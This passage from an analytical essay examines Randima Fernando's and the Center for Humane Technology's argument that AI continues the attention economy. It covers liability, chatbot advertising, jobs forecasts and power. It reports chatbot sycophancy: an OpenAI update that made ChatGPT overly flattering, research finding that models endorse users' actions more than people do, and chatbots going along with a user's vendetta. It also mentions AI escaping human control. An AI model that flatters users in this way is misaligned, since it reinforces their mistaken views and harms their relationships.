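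CHT's policy staff took up two of the talk's themes, companionship and liability, in the courts. They worked on the cases of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long involvement with ChatGPT. Character.AI argued that the law should protect its chatbot's words as free speech. Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, sees this as a first step towards making chatbots legal persons, which would let companies blame the product for the harm. That may go too far, because by her own account the company relied on the rights of listeners, and people can have a right to hear something even if the machine that produced it has no rights.

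*The AI Roadmap*, which CHT published in 2026, turns these concerns into seven principles for how companies should build and use AI and how governments should regulate it. Carlton and Pete Furlong, a policy analyst, presented it in CHT's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. They want companies to answer for the harm their products do, respect users' humanity rather than exploit it, build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and be open about what their systems can do. CHT also wants AI to strengthen democracy and rights, and not to concentrate power.

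For each principle, CHT proposes changes to norms, laws and product design. For liability, the proposed norm is that AI is a product, not a service. A law could then give AI companies the same duties as carmakers, as a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would, and the threat of lawsuits would give them a reason to design safer products. This develops Raskin's remark about the supermarket. The call for slower releases has likewise become a demand for independent safety tests before release.

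The proposals on jobs are weaker. Furlong suggests apprenticeships, taxes that favor employing people, and payments by AI companies to help displaced workers, but he admits no single policy would change the incentives. He thinks investors have put trillions of dollars into AI because they expect it to automate work on a mass scale.

Harris and Raskin meanwhile promoted *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about AI's promise and dangers. They hoped it would start what they call the human movement, which they say includes everything from new laws to smiling at a baby on a plane. That description is too broad to give supporters much guidance, and the Roadmap was partly meant to provide it.

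In June 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch them off for everyone. Guirado responded in the Center for Humane Technology's newsletter that governments needed steady safety and transparency standards rather than sudden emergency orders. She also questioned whether one company or one government should have so much control over who can use AI. In the same newsletter, she announced a fellowship for people who study AI from other angles, including human relationships and spirituality.

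CHT continued some of its work on social media. It still offered its course on humane technology, and Harris still supported age limits and design rules for children's apps. In the Roadmap episode, he welcomed moves by Australia, Denmark, Spain and France to ban social media for younger teenagers, but he used them mainly as encouragement for the campaign on AI. He said that he and Raskin had talked in 2013 about the need for a trial of social media like those of the tobacco companies, and that it had taken 13 years to happen.

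### Fernando's position

Fernando stayed at CHT but did not return to management. On the August 2026 Awakin Call, he said that managers often can't speak openly because of legal, staffing or financial matters, and that this was partly why he had wanted to leave executive director roles. He now works as an individual contributor, doing specialist work without running a team. He said he tries not to seek promotion or a big raise, which he thinks should make him easier to work with.

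There is little public detail about what this work involves. The hosts of the call credited "his team" with developing the principles behind CHT's course, which suggests that training is still a large part of the work. They also described him as meeting with technology leaders who "suddenly become very obtuse" when someone asks about jobs. Fernando was describing how such leaders behave in interviews, and he did not say that he had questioned them himself.

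Fernando's audiences are smaller and more specialized than those of Harris and Raskin. He speaks mostly to Buddhist and nonprofit groups and to professionals who want to build technology differently. At the end of the Awakin call, he gave out his work email address and invited anyone with real influence in a company, a legislature or a boardroom to write to him.

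## Why does Fernando see AI as a continuation of the attention economy, and does the argument hold?

Fernando's case for treating AI as a continuation of the attention economy rests more on incentives than on attention. He has not set it out in one place, but his interviews since about 2023 add up to an argument in five steps:

1. A company's incentives predict its conduct better than its stated aims do.
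2. Competition traps companies, because one that holds back loses to one that doesn't.
3. AI speeds up whatever system it enters.
4. The present economic system is extractive, meaning that it uses things up faster than they can recover.
5. AI will therefore multiply the harm unless the rules change.

On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in June 2026, Fernando applied the first step to AI companies. He said the companies talk constantly about safety, but that only about 5% of their staff work on it. He gave no source for the figure, and a headcount leaves out computing power and any safety work by other engineers. Still, a company's spending is usually better evidence of its priorities than its public statements.

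The second step is the multipolar trap from his work on social media. Fernando told Lion's Roar that AI companies rush out tools that generate images, audio and video without considering the effect on sense-making, CHT's word for a society's ability to work out what is true and discuss it. He is concerned not only about the fakes but also that real footage will stop settling arguments once people know that anyone can fake a video.

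In the third step of his argument, Fernando calls technology humanity's "greatest accelerator" and AI the extreme case. In his conversation with Hübl, he argues that AI improves faster than computer chips because better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters of machines compound one another. Every company then asks how AI can speed up its existing work.

The fourth step is the weakest. Fernando models extraction on oil, which took millions of years to form and which people are burning in a few hundred. He thinks phones similarly break up attention faster than sleep and rest can restore it. The definition works for oil because geologists can estimate both rates. Nobody has measured how fast public trust recovers, so "extraction" is only a metaphor when applied to trust. Acceleration can also help recovery, since an AI that finds oil faster might also design better batteries. Fernando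 accepts this, but he expects extraction to outpace recovery because most inventive effort already goes into it. The fifth step therefore depends on a forecast about which side AI will help more, and incentives alone are not enough to establish that.

### Systems before people

Fernando's habit of blaming systems comes partly from Buddhism. He relies on dependent co-arising, the idea that things arise when certain conditions come together and last only as long as those conditions do. His example is a candle, which needs a spark, fuel and oxygen and goes out when any of them is missing. He also likes a demonstration by the Zen teacher Thich Nhat Hanh, who held up a sheet of paper and said he could see a cloud, the rain and the logger's parents in it.

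A harmful product arises from conditions too, including investors, rivals, the pursuit of status and, Fernando adds, the thrill of discovery. If the chief executive leaves, the next one faces the same pressures. Fernando therefore calls the people in these jobs "placeholders" and talks more about misaligned systems than about bad people.

But a reformer who accepts the doctrine that everything has conditions still has to decide which ones to change. For that, Fernando turns to the systems analyst Donella Meadows, who ranked the places to intervene in a system. She put the mindset behind a system near the top and its rules lower down. Fernando would like to replace the mindset that treats growth as good and nature as something to extract, but he admits this is "a lot to ask for", and his practical proposals are mostly about rules.

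Fernando was harsher about individuals on the August 2026 Awakin Call. Blaming the system "doesn't mean there aren't bad people", he said. He said whistleblowers had shown that Facebook's leaders knew about problems and repeatedly chose not to fix them. Some of these were "just bad choices", and avoiding them would not have cost much revenue. He said he knew that even the worst choices have conditions behind them, but he still struggled to feel compassion for the people making them.

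This concession is important because if a fix would have cost Facebook little, competition did not force the company to reject it, and the multipolar trap can't explain the decision. Dependent co-arising doesn't excuse the people responsible either, because a leader's decision is one of the conditions that shape a product.

Anthropic, for example, chose differently in 2026 when it held back Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from general release and gave selected organizations access so they could secure their software first. Fernando praised this on the June podcast as putting "defense before offense". He also warned that rivals and open-source models would catch up, so by his own account one company's restraint only gives defenders more time.

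### Why both companies rush, and what liability changes

An example with invented payoffs shows how the trap works. Two companies must each choose whether to test a new AI product carefully or rush its release. If both are careful, each earns 3. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. If both rush, each earns 2. The table gives one company's earnings, and its last row subtracts a liability cost of 2 for rushing.

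| The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Rushes, no liability | 4 | 2 |
| Rushes, liability cost of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without liability, a company earns more by rushing whatever its rival does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. The rival has the same incentive, so both rush and earn 2 each, although both could have earned 3 by being careful. With liability, a company earns more by being careful in either case. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. Both are then careful, so neither pays the penalty and each earns 3.

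This is the logic behind Fernando's demand to put the cost of harm back on companies' balance sheets. The penalty has to be larger than the gain from rushing, which is 1. A penalty of 0.5 would leave both companies rushing and make them poorer. Fernando made the same complaint on the Awakin Call, where he said big technology companies treat a few billion dollars in fines as acceptable.

Companies also discount a penalty they may never have to pay. If courts hold them responsible for only one harmful release in four, an award of 8 has an expected cost of 2, and an award of 4 only cancels the gain from rushing. For harms that nobody can yet foresee, Fernando wants a way to penalize a company for having "[run] ahead irresponsibly". That resembles ordinary negligence law, under which liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care.

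Fernando uses car safety as his model. In June he said that carmakers were slow to spend money on it until the public stopped accepting road deaths and regulators and insurers created rewards and penalties. Governments then kept updating the traffic rules as cars changed. He called AI "a harder version of this".

It is harder partly because a country can bind only the companies within its reach. Suppose the penalty in the example applies to only one company, which is careful and earns 1, while its rival rushes and earns 4. Liability has then protected the first company's customers but also given the market to the less careful firm, which is what people fear when they say that regulation would let China win. Countries can partly solve this problem for cars by requiring imports to meet their safety rules. Governments can do the same for chatbots sold to their citizens, but not for a model that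 a foreign laboratory or army keeps for its own use.

### Chatbots that sell attention

The comparison with social media fits best where companies earn money from people's conversations with chatbots, and the evidence for it grew in 2026. In February, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The system infers what someone wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, and it covered 83 countries (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

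OpenAI says that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels them clearly and that advertisers can't see private conversations. During the test, it showed no ads to users it believed to be under 18, or next to conversations on topics such as mental health and politics. These are real differences from a social media feed, where the algorithm that ranks posts also serves the advertising business. But they are promises by the company, and Fernando's first step is a reason to watch whether OpenAI keeps them if they start to reduce its revenue.

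Chatbots also change the problem Fernando found in feeds, because users tell ChatGPT what they want, so it does not have to guess from their clicks. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) promotes this to advertisers, explaining that people arrive with "clear goals" and describe their constraints. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases, so OpenAI can profit from steering a decision as well as from prolonging a conversation. Fernando anticipated this in June 2026 when he said that companies were competing to be the place where people express their intentions.

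Flattery is the closest parallel to engagement. Fernando argues that people like agreement, so chatbots that always agree exploit a known weakness. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update unintentionally made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is almost exactly the error in Fernando's story about car crashes, except that it involved ratings instead of glances, and OpenAI made it before ChatGPT carried any ads.

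Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trains its model on users' approval therefore has a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery.

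The evidence on dependence is weaker. In a study published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

CHT has sometimes claimed more than its evidence supports. Raskin said on the June podcast that chatbots were better than any human at talking people out of conspiracy theories. In a correction on *What Do We Mean by Human Tech?* (2026), CHT said the study had found AI only very slightly more persuasive than human experts.

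Fernando himself described a danger that does not depend on bad incentives. He told Lion's Roar that even a compassionate chatbot that protects privacy and avoids stereotypes could harm children who rely on it, because they would get too little practice with difficult people. If so, removing advertising and flattery would not be enough, since a chatbot built by a well-meaning charity could do the same harm.

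### Harms that do not pass through attention

Advertising is still a small part of the AI business. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after a surge on Cyber Monday (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026)). Ads made up roughly 6% of that at their peak, while Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from ads. The research firm Sacra estimates that more than half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses.

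These customers create different incentives. When someone spends an extra minute on a feed, the platform can show another ad at very little cost. An AI company has to pay for the computing power used in an extra hour of chatbot use, but earns nothing more from a subscriber on a flat monthly fee. It still wants subscribers to renew, which may give it a reason to make the chatbot flatter them, but it has less reason to prolong their conversations. Businesses that pay for AI to write software want the code to work.

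OpenAI may come to depend more on ads, since its total revenue barely grew in the autumn while its advertising kept expanding. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, concludes that OpenAI's path differs from Google's and Facebook's, but that its leaders hope to repeat what those companies did.

Many of AI's worst dangers have little to do with attention, whatever business model AI companies use. For example, an employer can replace a clerk with AI without capturing anyone's attention. On the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026, Harris listed job losses, surveillance, the concentration of wealth, criminal misuse and AI that escapes human control. Fernando has raised some of these dangers too. He told Hübl that powerful models were becoming impossible to regulate centrally because people could run them on their own phones.

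Liability works badly for downloadable models because the person who misuses one may have no money and the developer may be abroad. Raskin's proposal to make developers liable for whatever others do with their models would encourage caution, but it could also end the free release of useful models, since few developers could afford an unlimited risk. And if AI escaped human control, courts might no longer exist to award damages.

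CHT replies that social media and AI have competition in common, rather than advertising. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can AI be humane?*, Raskin says the question is whether "the incentives governing the race to deploy AI are good or bad". Harris calls social media a "baby AI" that only chose the order of posts and still did great damage.

The reply is good, but it makes the argument less distinctive. Competition also gives people cheaper food and better medicines. It does harm when companies can push costs onto others. Economists have long called these costs externalities, as does Fernando. His argument becomes a sound and familiar case for making companies pay for the damage they cause, but it doesn't establish how much damage AI will do. The example of social media doesn't establish that either, especially since researchers still disagree about how much harm its "baby AI" caused.

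### The jobs forecast

Fernando's most testable prediction about AI, made to Lion's Roar around late 2023, was that it would displace "hundreds of millions of people" from their jobs over "the next few years". He expected office jobs to go first and named programming and customer service among those at risk. He told Hübl this would happen because, once AI does most of a task, a business owner sees that one person can do the work of four, and that four people also need managing, healthcare and holidays.

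Global figures had shown no job losses on that scale by 2026. In January the International Labour Organization projected that 186 million people worldwide would be unemployed that year for any reason, or 4.9% of the workforce, about the same rate as before. Unemployment figures leave out displaced workers who find other jobs or stop looking, but losses in the hundreds of millions would be hard to miss.

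The evidence from the United States is mixed. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of jobs Americans did was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of technology. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, using payroll records, found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Young software developers and customer service workers were among those affected, as Fernando had predicted. Both studies came out before AI agents spread through offices in 2026, and the "few years" in Fernando's late 2023 prediction have not quite passed. So far he seems to have correctly predicted which jobs would be affected first, but greatly overestimated how many.

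His reasoning also overlooks possible growth in demand. One worker replaces four only if the company sells the same amount as before, and if AI makes legal advice or software much cheaper, people may buy more of it. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds in Fortune that using AI responsibly can require more layers of checking and supervision. Harris answers such reassurances by arguing that a tractor replaced only farm labor, whereas AI could replace every kind of mental work at once, leaving displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. That is a serious argument about the long run, but it is little help in predicting when this would happen.

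Fernando said that nobody had explained why mass job displacement wouldn't happen, but someone who predicts it has to give reasons too. He made a stronger point when he complained that executives promise new jobs without mentioning the net effect on employment.

The center has not settled on one message about jobs. In *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*, Angelo (2026) reports Harris's February 2026 warning that the global job market could collapse by 2027 if AI goes unchecked. But in the center's *What is Really Going On with AI and Jobs?*, the lesson of a conversation with two researchers is "not to panic", because employers and governments can still choose how to redesign work.

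### Benefits and the distribution of power

Fernando grants that AI could advance medicine, clean energy and carbon removal. He also thinks well-tested chatbots could help some of the many people who can't see a therapist, and he finds recent models useful for questions about meditation. On the Awakin Call he recommended narrow questions, short chats and regular checks with a human teacher, because a chatbot will go along with an angry user's vendetta.

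But Fernando says people must be able to work out what is true, choose wisely and feel economically secure before society can enjoy AI's benefits. "You can't get to all the good things if society breaks down before that," he told Hübl. Harris makes the related point that AI's benefits can't prevent its harms, while those harms can undo the benefits. A cure for cancer, for instance, would not stop an AI that had escaped control.

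This argument is convincing for a collapse of society but less so for smaller harms. Delay also harms people, including patients who die before a treatment arrives. Some benefits do prevent harm. Fernando's own defense-first policy, for example, assumes that AI can find software flaws early enough for people to fix them before criminals attack.

He used the same idea in August 2026 to discuss who should control AI. If a few companies hold it, he said, the public can't see what those companies are doing, and they may capture their regulators. If everyone has it, malicious users gain an advantage, because an attacker only has to use a flaw while a defender has to repair it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, sees more merit in spreading AI beyond two countries and a few dominant firms. It argues this would weaken their hold over everyone else and reduce groupthink, though it also expects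 new risks.

Fernando's principle of matching power with responsibility describes the dilemma well but gives no guidance on how widely to share any particular model. Giving defenders access first and widening it later is more specific, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender and when they are ready. Anthropic itself chose who got Mythos first, so this remedy for spreading AI too widely left a great deal of power with one company.

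Fernando does not expect things to go well by default. He told the Awakin audience that humanity would "run into a wall" and that people would then rise up and demand change. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that a society can lose the shared understanding it needs to repair itself, because the crisis might destroy that understanding. He wants to use research, lawsuits and publicity to "bring the consequences of the future close", so that people demand new rules before the worst damage occurs.
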